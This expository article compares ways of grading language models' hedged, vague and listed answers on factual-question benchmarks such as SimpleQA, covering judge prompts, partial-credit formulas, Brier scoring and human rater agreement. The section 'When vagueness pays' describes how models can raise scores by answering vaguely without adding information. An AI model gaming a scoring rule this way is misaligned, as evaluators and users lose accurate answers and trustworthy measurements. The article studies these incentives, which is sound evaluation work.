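The ranges fix some unreasonable grades. One model gave the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,532, when the reference answer is 2,111,578. The judge marked this incorrect under OpenAI's prompt, but it is correct under the new range. On the same set of questions, the ranges raised the combined score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by about two points. The ranges can also be generous. The castle question asks for the exact number of visitors, but any figure from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 now passes.

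But the prompt still includes the puzzling examples from OpenAI's version. In them, "Malia." is incorrect, while "one of them is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other one" is an abstention. With a reference answer of 120k and a range of 118k to 122k, "100k" is incorrect, while "around 100k" is an abstention.

The judge must now consider only the part of the reply that directly answers the question, and ignore additional facts or corrections to the question unless they contradict the reference answer. This should settle cases like the governor of Assam. The prompt also has more examples of abstentions, including replies in which the model writes that it cannot find any information.

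### What happens to a list of guesses

The committed-answer rule is the most important change for hedged answers. A reply may mention several candidates, provided it eventually commits to one as the most likely, and the judge grades that one. A reply that never commits counts as an abstention.

OpenAI's prompt lists the example with three pairs of names among the incorrect replies. Haas and colleagues moved it to the abstentions and added "I'm not sure which one" at the end to make the lack of commitment explicit.

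The two sets of rules give the same grade to five of the seven Curie replies and disagree about the two that list years:

| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain" | Correct | Correct |
| (b) "either 1911 or 1913" | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| (c) "1911 or 1913, more likely 1911" | Incorrect | Correct |
| (d) "the early 1910s" | Not attempted | Not attempted |
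| (e) "it may have been 1908" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| (f) "she won two, but I can't recall the years" | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| (g) "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted |

Reply (c) moves all the way from incorrect to correct. This seems right, because a reader can tell from "more likely 1911" which year to use, and mentioning 1913 is just being honest about the alternative.

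Haas and colleagues introduced the rule so that a model could not get credit by listing guesses until one was right. Under the rule, a list with no favourite scores the same as "I don't know", and a list with a favourite scores the same as the favourite alone.

In principle, SimpleQA's original rule already denied credit to replies that listed several answers, and it graded them as errors, which is harsher than grading them as abstentions. But judges seem to have applied the rule inconsistently. OpenAI's prompt also allows hedging and guessing if the reply contains the full reference answer, and a judge could easily read that as accepting "either 1911 or 1913". Haas and colleagues stress that they want graders to treat lists *consistently* as abstentions.

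Whether (b) is graded incorrect or not attempted doesn't affect plain accuracy, since neither counts as correct, but it matters a great deal for scores that subtract points for errors. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention, and minus *p* for an error, with *p* depending on how serious errors are. With *p* set to 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero. "Either 1911 or 1913" would lose nine points under SimpleQA's rules and none under Google's.

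One problem with the committed-answer rule is that it treats even a very slight preference as a full answer, so "1911 or 1913, perhaps marginally more likely 1911" gets the same grade as "1911". That follows from ignoring hedges, but it makes the grade depend on a few words. Another problem is that the judge has to recognise less explicit preferences. "1911, or possibly 1913" seems to favour 1911, but none of the prompt's four examples of correct replies lists several candidates and then chooses one, so the judge has only the general rule to follow.

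The prompt's explanation for the abstentions doesn't quite fit either. One reason it gives for that grade is that the reply lacks the important information in the reference answer, but the list of three pairs includes "Malia and Sasha", which is the reference answer. Haas and colleagues added a separate line about uncommitted lists that covers this case, so a careful judge should still reach the intended grade.

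Google's rule also discards useful information, because it counts both "either 1911 or 1913" and "I don't know" as abstentions. Someone trying to date Curie's prize would much rather hear the first. The question behind partial credit is whether replies like the first deserve a grade of their own.

### Practice in 2026

Researchers have not settled on either version. Several papers still use OpenAI's original prompt, including *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026), on training models to search, and *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about recent news. *LiveNewsBench* keeps the rule that "around 100k" is an abstention. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also uses the original prompt, although it studies the failures of model judges. In one of its variants, the judge writes out its reasoning before grading.

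Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adapted the prompt for *SEALQA*, which tests models on questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. They kept the list of three pairs among the incorrect replies, dropped the rule about significant figures, and added a rule that a reply gets no credit if it contains any internal inconsistency. For example, if the right number of basketball players is eight, a reply that states eight but lists seven names is incorrect.

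The rule from Pham and colleagues conflicts with Google's committed-answer rule when a model corrects itself. Suppose a reply starts by giving seven players, notices one more and concludes that there are eight. It should pass under Google's rules because it has committed to the right answer, but it fails under a literal reading of the rule from Pham and colleagues. Their stricter approach may suit long answers to difficult questions, where a reader needs to trust the working as well as the conclusion.

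The prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* also counts replies such as "X or Y" or "maybe X or Y" as incorrect unless every candidate is right. It is stricter than SimpleQA about vague answers, because it counts any attempt that doesn't include the correct answer as incorrect. Only an explicit refusal, or a statement that the model cannot answer, counts as a refusal.

The most lenient prompt may be the one in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, where a reply is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the correct answer. "Either 1911 or 1913" and "the early 1910s" both arguably cover 1911, so the judge could accept both. If it rejects either one, that reply counts as an error, because even a guess counts as an attempt. The judge must also ignore linguistic cues, so it may not be able to use the words "more likely" to tell (c) from (b).

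*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) adds a fourth grade, "partial answer", for replies that are accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. This limits abstentions to replies that refuse, leave out the answer, admit to not knowing it, or ask for more context or tools.

The table shows how a literal-minded judge would probably grade two of the Curie replies under each prompt:

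| Prompt | "either 1911 or 1913" | "the early 1910s" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Pham and colleagues | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Haas and colleagues | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| *Why Don't You Know?* | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Correct or incorrect | Correct or incorrect |
| *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* | Incorrect or partial | Partial |

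A paper's "not attempted" rate can therefore mean quite different things depending on the prompt, even when the label is the same.

High agreement between judges and people does not show which prompt is best. Pham and colleagues had two of their team grade 100 answers and settle their differences, and the judge matched the agreed grades 98% of the time. In *Why Don't You Know?*, agreement was also 98% on questions with a single answer, based on 50 replies from each of five models. But the human annotator in that paper followed the same guidelines as the judge, so the figure shows that both could apply the rules and is little evidence that the rules are sensible. The models were also told to give only a short answer, which probably left few hedged replies to disagree about.

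The judge can vary along with the prompt. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the UK AI Security Institute's implementation of both benchmarks, uses GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.5 as the default judge for SimpleQA and GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1.0 for SimpleQA Verified. Someone who runs both with these defaults can't attribute a difference in scores to the grading rules alone, because the questions and the judge also differ. Haas and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using GPT-4.1 for both benchmarks when they compared them.

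Another approach is to discourage hedging. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page (2026), the research group Epoch AI uses Google's grading prompt, but since August 2026 it has told the tested models that they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers and should give their single best guess. Epoch chose this wording after trying nine instructions on 12 models. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions that models declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1%.

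Telling models to guess avoids most of the difficulty with lists and abstentions. It also makes comparisons of knowledge fairer, because models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Without the instruction, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. But OpenAI designed SimpleQA partly to measure whether models decline questions they can't answer, and it can't measure that when models are told to guess.

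## The view that vague and incomplete answers deserve partial credit

Telling models to guess keeps most vague answers out of a test, but people still get them in ordinary use. "The early 1910s" is more informative than "I don't know" and less informative than "1911", but SimpleQA's three grades can't reflect that ranking.

Supporters of partial credit also worry that the three grades encourage models to invent details. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, describe asking ChatGPT when a professor named Mark Bils was born. It gave three different dates, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958. Answering "1958" would have given the reader all the information the model could reliably provide. But if a grader gives no credit for the year alone, the model might as well invent a day. People adjust the detail to what they know, so a parent gives a child's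 full date of birth, while a fan may give only the decade in which a celebrity was born.

### A fixed half mark

The simplest scheme gives half a mark to any answer between correct and incorrect. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, offers this as an option. According to *Model Grading*, a page of Inspect's documentation, the standard judge grades replies only as correct or incorrect unless a researcher tells it to give partial credit to answers that are "not entirely right but come close". Inspect converts partial credit to 0.5 by default.

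That wording doesn't fit "the early 1910s" well, because the answer is entirely correct but vague. It arguably fits "it may have been 1908" better, because 1908 is close to 1911, so a judge could give half a mark to a wrong year. The standard scale also has no grade for abstention, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as an error.

An older scale does separate errors from abstentions. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, a benchmark of 4,409 questions for systems that look up information before answering, had human graders use four levels:

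- *Perfect* (1): the reply answers the question correctly and makes nothing up.
- *Acceptable* (0.5): the reply is useful but may contain minor errors that don't harm its usefulness.
- *Missing* (0): the system doesn't know, returns nothing or asks for clarification.
- *Incorrect* (−1): the reply gives wrong or irrelevant information.

The half mark here is for small errors, and the definitions don't mention vagueness. Only the human graders give half marks. The automatic version merges "perfect" and "acceptable" into one grade worth a full mark, so it gives no partial credit.

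### Credit by level of detail

GRANOLA QA, the method that Yona and colleagues propose, gives each question several reference answers, ordered from fine to coarse. For the author of *The Adding Machine*, they are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". The grader looks for the finest one that the reply matches and computes two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the reply matches any of them and 0 otherwise. Informativeness depends on the position *i* of the match in the list:

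informativeness = exp(−λ × (*i* − 1))

A match with the most specific answer on the list scores 1, and each step down the list multiplies the score by the same factor. The evaluator picks λ, which sets how fast credit falls. If λ is 0.5, the second answer is worth 0.61 and the third 0.37. An "I don't know" scores zero for informativeness and doesn't count toward the accuracy figure, which makes that figure a kind of accuracy on attempted questions.

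For the Curie question, the list might be "1911", "the 1910s" and "the early twentieth century". "The early 1910s" would then be accurate and score 0.61 for informativeness. The original method matches answers by how many words they share, which works for bare answers but not for hedged ones. "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain" shares one of its nine words with "1911", so its overlap score is 0.2 out of 1. Hedged replies would need a model judge to do the matching.

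Yona and colleagues had a language model write the coarser answers for 12,452 existing questions, using short descriptions from the public database Wikidata. They checked the answers to 124 questions by hand and found all were true, but about 6% were too obvious to be informative, such as "a music label" when the question asks for one.

They then tested Google's PaLM 2 models. Counting coarse answers as correct raised measured accuracy by only about five points when the models answered normally, because the models tended to give specific answers even when wrong. The gain was nearly 20 points with DRAG, a method that samples several answers and has a language model state what they have in common. DRAG would reduce the three dates for Bils to "1958".

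The 20-point difference is between two ways of grading the same DRAG answers, so it doesn't measure how much DRAG improved them. With the medium-sized PaLM 2, half of the normal answers were wrong at every level of detail. DRAG reduced errors to about 36% and abstained on 7% of questions. That left about 57% right at some level, about seven points more than the maximum of 50% for normal answers.

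Later researchers have tried to get models to choose how specific to be, and to measure specificity better. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims as less specific ones, which made answers to SimpleQA questions more factual but less detailed. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) estimates how specific a text is without using reference answers. Its scale runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more specific text. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55. Across four benchmarks, models' wrong answers were somewhat more specific (66.0) than their right ones (69.6). This fits the idea that models give more detail than they know, but the questions they got wrong also had much more specific reference answers, so those questions may have been harder.

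Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, replace λ with a calculation. They treat a date as a claim that narrows down a range of 1,000 years, and give credit for how far it narrows it:

credit = log(1,000 / width of the answer) / log(1,000 / width of the finest answer)

The widths are in years. Their questions ask for birth and death dates, so the most precise answer is a day, and a correct year earns 0.54. The Curie question asks only for a year. "The early 1910s" covers a third of a decade, so it earns log 300 / log 1,000, or about 0.83. "The 1910s" earns 0.67 and "the twentieth century" 0.33. Wrong answers score −1 and abstentions score zero.

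The table shows how each scheme would probably score the seven replies:

| Reply | Inspect with partial credit | CRAG, human grading | GRANOLA informativeness (λ = 0.5) | Ellinger and Groh's formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) "either 1911 or 1913" | 0.5 | 0.5 or −1 | Unclear | −1 |
| (c) "1911 or 1913, more likely 1911" | 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 or 1 | 1 | −1 |
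| (d) "the early 1910s" | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| (e) "it may have been 1908" | 0 or 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (f) "she won two, but I can't recall the years" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (g) "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lists score poorly in the last column because Ellinger and Groh read dates with a program that can't evaluate conflicting candidates. Their formula, as written, gives −1 to any answer that the program can't match, so "either 1911 or 1913" would score below "I don't know". They acknowledge that they don't credit the useful information in such lists. The formula could be applied to a list's combined width, which is two years for two candidate years and would score 0.90.

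### Credit by expressed confidence

None of these schemes distinguishes "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain" from plain "1911". A grader who wants the hedge to count can turn it into a probability and compare that with the outcome. The usual measure is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the expressed probability that the answer is right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

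The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, so a model gets the best (lowest) expected score by expressing its real confidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it expresses 70% confidence, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it sounds certain, the expected score is 0.30, and if it expresses 50%, it is 0.25. Adding "I'm not sure, but" to every answer would therefore worsen a model's score whenever it was right.

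Suppose readers take "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain" to mean 60%, "more likely 1911" to mean 70% and "it may have been 1908" to mean 40%:

| Reply | *p* | *y* | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| (c) "1911 or 1913, more likely 1911" | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| (e) "it may have been 1908" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Plain "1911" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
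| Plain "1908" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Hedging improves the wrong answer's score much more than it worsens the right answer's. But (a) and (e) get the same score, even though only (a) gives the right year. The Brier score measures how well the expressed confidence fits the outcome, so it needs to be reported with an accuracy figure.

It also doesn't penalize vagueness. "The early 1910s" is true and sounds certain, so it gets a perfect score of zero, just like "1911". "Either 1911 or 1913" would get 0.25 if readers took it as 50% for each year and the grader scored the probability for 1911. The last two replies give no year that could be assigned a probability.

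Graders also need to assign probabilities to hedged wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses three small language models to rate how confident a reply sounds, ignoring whether it is true. Each model rates the reply three times from 0 to 100, with human ratings of common phrases in the prompt as a guide. The paper then fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the nine ratings. The distribution's mean represents how confident the reply typically sounds, and its spread shows how much the raters disagree.

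If a distribution replaces the single number, the expected Brier score is the variance plus (mean − *y*)². If the mean for (a) is 0.6 and all the raters agree, the score is still 0.16. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance adds 0.04 and the score worsens to 0.20. An ambiguous phrase therefore worsens a model's expected score even when the average reader understands it as intended.

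The paper recommends its own measure, Faithfulness Divergence, which penalises a misleading phrase more when raters agree about it. This makes sense for diagnosis, because a false answer that everyone reads as confident will mislead everyone. But the measure isn't a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't guarantee that expressing one's actual confidence gets the best score.

### Correct answers that the references miss

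A Brier score is only as reliable as the grader's decisions about which answers are right. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) used exact-match grades to choose among several ways of adjusting models' stated confidence. On 141 answers, the chosen adjustments improved the Brier score by 0.239 over the unadjusted confidence when exact match did the grading, but worsened it by 0.103 when humans graded the same answers. Exact match had rejected 42% of the right answers, so low confidence in those answers looked justified. On a new set of questions, the human-graded score worsened by only 0.017, which could be chance.

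Model judges that are given only the reference answers make a milder version of this mistake. They can fail to credit correct answers that are less specific than the reference. One question asked where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from, and the reference answer was Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. A judge that could only choose between correct and incorrect gave "Melbourne" zero. They can also fail to credit answers that include only some of a question's many right answers, or that are more recent than the reference. "Columbus" got zero as the largest city in Ohio because the reference answer was still Cleveland.

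Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm to catch such answers. It works as follows:

1. A language model searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short note of the relevant facts.
2. The judge decides whether the reply commits to one answer. No answer scores 0, and several candidates with no choice between them score 0.25. Doubt followed by an answer still counts as one answer.
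3. The judge compares a committed answer with the references. A match, or a more precise answer that fits a reference, scores 1.
4. If there is no match, the judge consults the note. The answer scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
5. If the note doesn't settle the matter, a coarser answer scores 0.85, and an answer that gives only some of the requested items scores 0.6. For any other answer, the judge uses its own knowledge and gives 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure or 0 for incorrect.

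A false statement about the exact thing asked cuts the mark to a quarter. The final score is 90% this mark and 10% the judge's estimate of how likely a careful fact-checker is to accept the answer.

Ignoring that last 10%, replies (a) and (c) would score 1, "either 1911 or 1913" would score 0.25, and the last three replies would score 0. "The early 1910s" would probably score 1, because a note that gives 1911 supports it. FactForm's intermediate scores mostly reflect doubt about whether an answer is correct, so a vague answer that is clearly true loses no marks. This makes FactForm better at detecting correct answers, but it is only partly a scheme for partial credit. It also doesn't distinguish abstentions from errors, since both score 0.

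Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new answers from the dataset behind *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. People checked 400 of them against the facts and judged 384 to be either correct or incorrect. The same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did the judging for all four graders:

| Grader | Mean score of wrong answers | Mean shortfall of right answers | Balanced error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
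| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |
| Binary judge | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| Five-point judge | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| Holistic judge (any score from 0 to 1) | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.921 |

Balanced error is the average of the two columns before it. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The five-point and holistic judges could give partial credit, but their balanced error was slightly higher than the binary judge's.

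FactForm does better than the other judges because it accepts correct answers that they reject. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in the original dataset are factually correct. Giving FactForm's note to the other three judges lowered their balanced error to between 0.095 and 0.097, so the retrieved facts explain about half of the gap between them and FactForm. The binary judge did better than FactForm on answers that the dataset labels correct.

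The result also depends on the judge model. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071 on the 285 answers that every grader scored, compared with about 0.05 for the other graders, though the difference could be chance. FactForm still ranked answers better than the others did. But it costs about four times as much, so a researcher with complete, up-to-date references has little reason to use it.

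### Who sets the weights

Critics can fairly ask why "the early 1910s" should be worth 0.5, 0.61 or 0.83. Ellinger and Groh's formula looks more objective than a half mark, but someone still has to choose the starting range. A reader who knows that Curie was a modern scientist might start with 100 years instead of 1,000, and the same reply would then earn 0.74. The formula also measures how much a reply narrows the range, which may not match how useful the reply is. Someone filling in a form that requires a year can't use "the early 1910s".

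Feng and colleagues checked whether their weights mattered by trying 729 alternative sets. Balanced error stayed between 0.073 and 0.081, and every set beat all three judges. This is reassuring about FactForm but provides little evidence about partial credit. Only about 1% of the answers reached the marks for coarser and partial answers, and about 2% reached the mark for several candidates, so those weights could hardly have changed the result.

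A better reply is that giving no credit is also a choice of weight. Scoring "the early 1910s" at zero treats it as worth exactly as much as "I don't know", and almost nobody who wanted to know the date would agree. Publishing the number of answers in each category would let readers who dislike the weights apply their own.

### When vagueness pays

Partial credit can give a vague answer a higher expected score than a specific one. Suppose a model is sure that the prize came in the early 1910s and has a probability *p* of naming the right year. On CRAG's scale, naming a year has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If the vague answer scores 0.5, naming a year has a higher expected score only when *p* is above 0.75. If the vague answer scores 0.83, *p* has to be above 0.91, so a model that was 90% sure of 1911 would have a higher expected score if it said "the early 1910s", even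 though most people would rather have the year.

Ellinger and Groh measured how much scores rise when every answer is vague. They took models' answers about when famous people were born or died and shortened any date more precise than a year to just the year. For Ministral 3 3B, a small model, accuracy rose from 38% to 75% and average credit from −0.24 to 0.15, although the change added no information to the answers.

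Selective vagueness can earn still more credit. The same model, trained to give only the detail on which at least 80% of its sampled answers had agreed, earned an average credit of 0.30. Two other small models also did better with this training than with blanket vagueness, one only barely. The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, did worse, earning 0.16 with training against 0.30 with blanket vagueness. A scoring rule that rewards selective vagueness therefore doesn't always favour a model trained for it over one that is vague about everything.

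Empty answers are a more serious problem. In another test, Ellinger and Groh ranked right answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, and used detail only to choose between two right answers. Generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against all four models, with or without training. The remedy is to give no credit for anything a reader could infer from the question. Yona and colleagues tried to keep such answers off their lists, such as "Earth" for where someone was born. They concede that lucky guesses are harder to exclude, since a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name.

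Much of the incentive to answer vaguely comes from the penalty for errors. On questions about places, training raised Ministral's average credit from −0.12 to 0.05 when the penalty for an error was one point, but the same training lowered it from 0.44 to 0.11 when there was no penalty. Benchmark designers who want precise answers can therefore reduce the penalty and still give partial credit.

### What "probably" means

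Scoring by expressed confidence assumes that a phrase stands for a probability, but readers differ about which one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* measures this disagreement and includes it in the score using a Beta distribution. This works only if the model raters disagree in the way people do.

The evidence for this is limited. The model raters' scores had a high rank correlation with human ratings (0.85), but the prompt included human ratings from the same earlier study as the test ratings, which helped the models. A rank correlation can also be high when every model rating is ten points above the human one, and it doesn't show whether the model ratings vary as much as the human ones.

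If a model states its confidence as a percentage, as Wei and colleagues had models do on SimpleQA, graders can compute a Brier score without interpreting hedging words. But most replies that people read say "probably" or "I think", and a model that gives accurate percentages may still choose those words badly.

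## How far human raters agree on hedged answers

All three views of grading rely on human judgement at some point. Lin and colleagues labelled TruthfulQA's answers themselves, Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA's judge by reading its grades, and Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with people's verdicts. If people disagree about hedged answers, these checks can't be more reliable than the human judgements they depend on.

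Two careful raters can disagree about the Curie replies without getting any facts wrong. One may accept "the early 1910s" because it is true, while the other wants a year. One may read "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain" as fairly sure, while the other takes it as little better than a guess. They may also disagree about whether "either 1911 or 1913" counts as an answer. It helps to separate these disagreements because they have different remedies. A more precise question can settle how exact the answer must be, but not how much doubt "I think" expresses.

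### How exact an answer has to be

TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, began testing question-answering systems in 1999, and several assessors judged the same short responses. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) reports that the assessors had legitimate differences of opinion about whether a response answered the question, and concludes that "there is no such thing as a question with an obvious answer".

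The comparison between systems was still stable. This makes sense if a strict assessor is equally strict with every system, because that lowers all their scores together.

That reassurance may not carry over to hedged answers, because some models give vague answers much more often than others. Suppose one model answers 65 of 100 questions exactly and gets the other 35 wrong, while a second answers 60 exactly, gives true but vague answers to 20, and gets 20 wrong. A strict rater who accepts only exact answers would put the first model ahead, 65 to 60, but a lenient rater who also accepts the vague ones would put the second ahead, 80 to 65.

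Disagreement between raters also matters more on some questions than on others. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) points out that a question only helps to rank systems if some get it right and others get it wrong. In the paper's simulation, about 2,500 such questions are enough to tell two systems apart, but it takes about 15,000 questions if three quarters of them are too easy, too hard or wrongly labelled. Models probably hedge most on questions near the limit of their knowledge, which are also the questions most likely to distinguish between them.

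In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated answers from a chatbot that helps students with deferral policy. They gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for correctness and also rated its groundedness, which is how well the documents the chatbot retrieved support it. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.848 for groundedness but only 0.519 for correctness. Agreement on correctness was lower partly because the raters often split between the middle grade, 1, and the top grade, 2.

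Fleiss' kappa treats a split between scores of 1 and 2 the same as a split between 0 and 2. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can give less weight to smaller differences, and by that measure agreement on correctness was 0.687. The raters seem to have disagreed mostly about whether an answer deserved full marks, which is what they have to decide when an answer is vague or incomplete.

Some of the disagreement between raters comes from ambiguous questions. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger discuss a real search query about the year the US hockey team won the Olympics. The reference answers are 1960 and 1980, which are right for the men's ice hockey team, but the women's team won in 1998 and 2018. A reply that gives all four years could look like a list of guesses to one rater and the most complete answer to another. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reports a kappa of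 0.88 between two raters on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones.

### How much doubt a hedge expresses

Raters who only have to decide whether an answer is right may not need to interpret its hedges. According to *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), human judges graded answers by the correctness of their content, not by their hedges. But raters who score expressed confidence have to turn each hedge into a probability, and people differ widely in the probabilities they assign.

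In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled a 1951 report in which his office called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a policymaker said he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

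This anecdote involves only a handful of people, but their disagreement is striking because they had discussed the text and agreed on it. Raters who see a phrase for the first time in a model's reply have less information about what it means.

In a much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries read phrases from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel defines its phrases numerically, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Readers typically took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase.

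Disagreement between raters can change a Brier score a great deal. Suppose a model hedges a right answer with a phrase that one rater reads as 20% and another as 80%, as Kent's colleagues did. The first reading gives a score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and the second gives (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower is better, so the same answer looks badly underconfident on the first reading and almost ideal on the second. Averaging the two readings before scoring gives 50% and a score of 0.25, while averaging the two scores gives 0.34. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the readings, which *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* keeps in its version of the score.

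Adding more raters doesn't correct a shared tendency to read hedges as closer to 50% than they should be. For example, if a model uses "very likely" for answers that are right 90% of the time, but raters take it to mean 70%, the model will look underconfident.

This kind of disagreement is less likely under the matching view but still possible. Under Google's committed-answer rule, a rater who reads the "possibly" in "1911, or possibly 1913" as a small chance will grade the reply correct, while one who reads it as an even chance will grade it as an abstention.

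### Whether the reply is an answer at all

Human raters agree least on replies that never reach a clear answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval, a benchmark of whether models abandon their answers when a user objects. SycEval uses a model judge, so they had four people label 48 of the replies as correct, incorrect or erroneous without seeing the judge's verdicts. Half of the replies were to mathematics questions and half were to medical ones.

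On the 38 complete replies, pairs of annotators agreed 77.6% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.63. Kappa was only 0.14 on the other ten replies, which had hit a length limit and stopped partway through.

Raters face a similar choice with truncated replies as with hedged ones. If a derivation is on track for the right number but stops too soon, one rater may credit the method while another gives no credit because the answer is missing. "She won two, but I can't recall the years" is a milder case, since it gives true information but doesn't fully answer the question. The comparison supports only limited conclusions, because a kappa based on ten replies could have been quite different on another ten.

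Gupta and colleagues left the truncated replies out of their main analysis of the judge. This was reasonable for their purpose, because labels that people barely agree on are a poor test of a judge. But the headline kappa of 0.63 therefore describes agreement only on the replies that were easier to label. A benchmark that has to grade every reply can't leave out the difficult ones.

Few studies report how well people agree on the "not attempted" grade or on hedged replies as a group, though either would be more useful to know. Kamalloo and colleagues' disagreement rate covers all kinds of answers together, and Kirichenko and colleagues' accuracy figure for abstentions compares a model judge with people rather than people with one another.

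Random samples may contain very few hedged replies, so a better way to fill this gap would be to deliberately collect a few hundred hedged and partly informative replies and have several people grade each one under the same rules. A second group could grade them without rules, because raters who follow a detailed prompt may agree on a grade that none of them would otherwise have chosen.

### Comparing kappas from different studies

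When one grade is rare, a low kappa can make raters look less reliable than they are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an extreme example from a different task, in which expert scientists judged human and AI reviewers' comments on research papers. Two experts agreed in 85.8% of 908 cases on whether a comment was correct, but kappa was 0.28. When they judged how significant the comments were on a three-level scale, they agreed in 59.9% of cases, yet kappa was slightly higher, at 0.31.

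The experts had probably rated about nine in ten comments correct. Agreement on the same 908 comments was 0.82 on another measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to lopsided grades. Depending on the measure, a researcher could describe the experts' agreement as fair or almost perfect.

"Not attempted" is often a rare grade, so the same thing could easily happen with hedged answers. The table gives the raw agreement where the studies report it:

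| Study | What people judged | Raters per item | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and colleagues | Complete replies, three labels | 4 | 38 | 77.6% | 0.63 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Truncated replies, three labels | 4 | 10 | Not reported | 0.14 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Correctness, 0 to 2 | 3 | 43 | Not reported | 0.52 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Groundedness, 0 to 2 | 3 | 39 | 89.7% unanimous | 0.85 |
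| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Correctness of review comments | 2 | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Significance of review comments, three levels | 2 | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 |

These kappas can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty, because the labels, the number of raters and the frequency of each grade differ between studies. Comparisons within a study are more informative. The same four people agreed much less about truncated replies than about complete ones, and the same three agreed less about correctness than about groundedness.

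### More labels, or clearer questions

One way to respond to disagreement is to give raters more labels. TREC's assessors used four: correct, inexact, unsupported and wrong (Lin, 2005; not the Lin of TruthfulQA). A correct response had to contain exactly the information requested and come with a document that let a reader verify the answer. An inexact response was close to correct but contained too much or too little information.

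Detailed labels preserve information that later users can regroup, but each extra label adds a boundary that raters can disagree about, as they did between 1 and 2 in *Unjamming Deferrals*. TruthfulQA's cut at 0.5 removes many of these disagreements and most of the detail.

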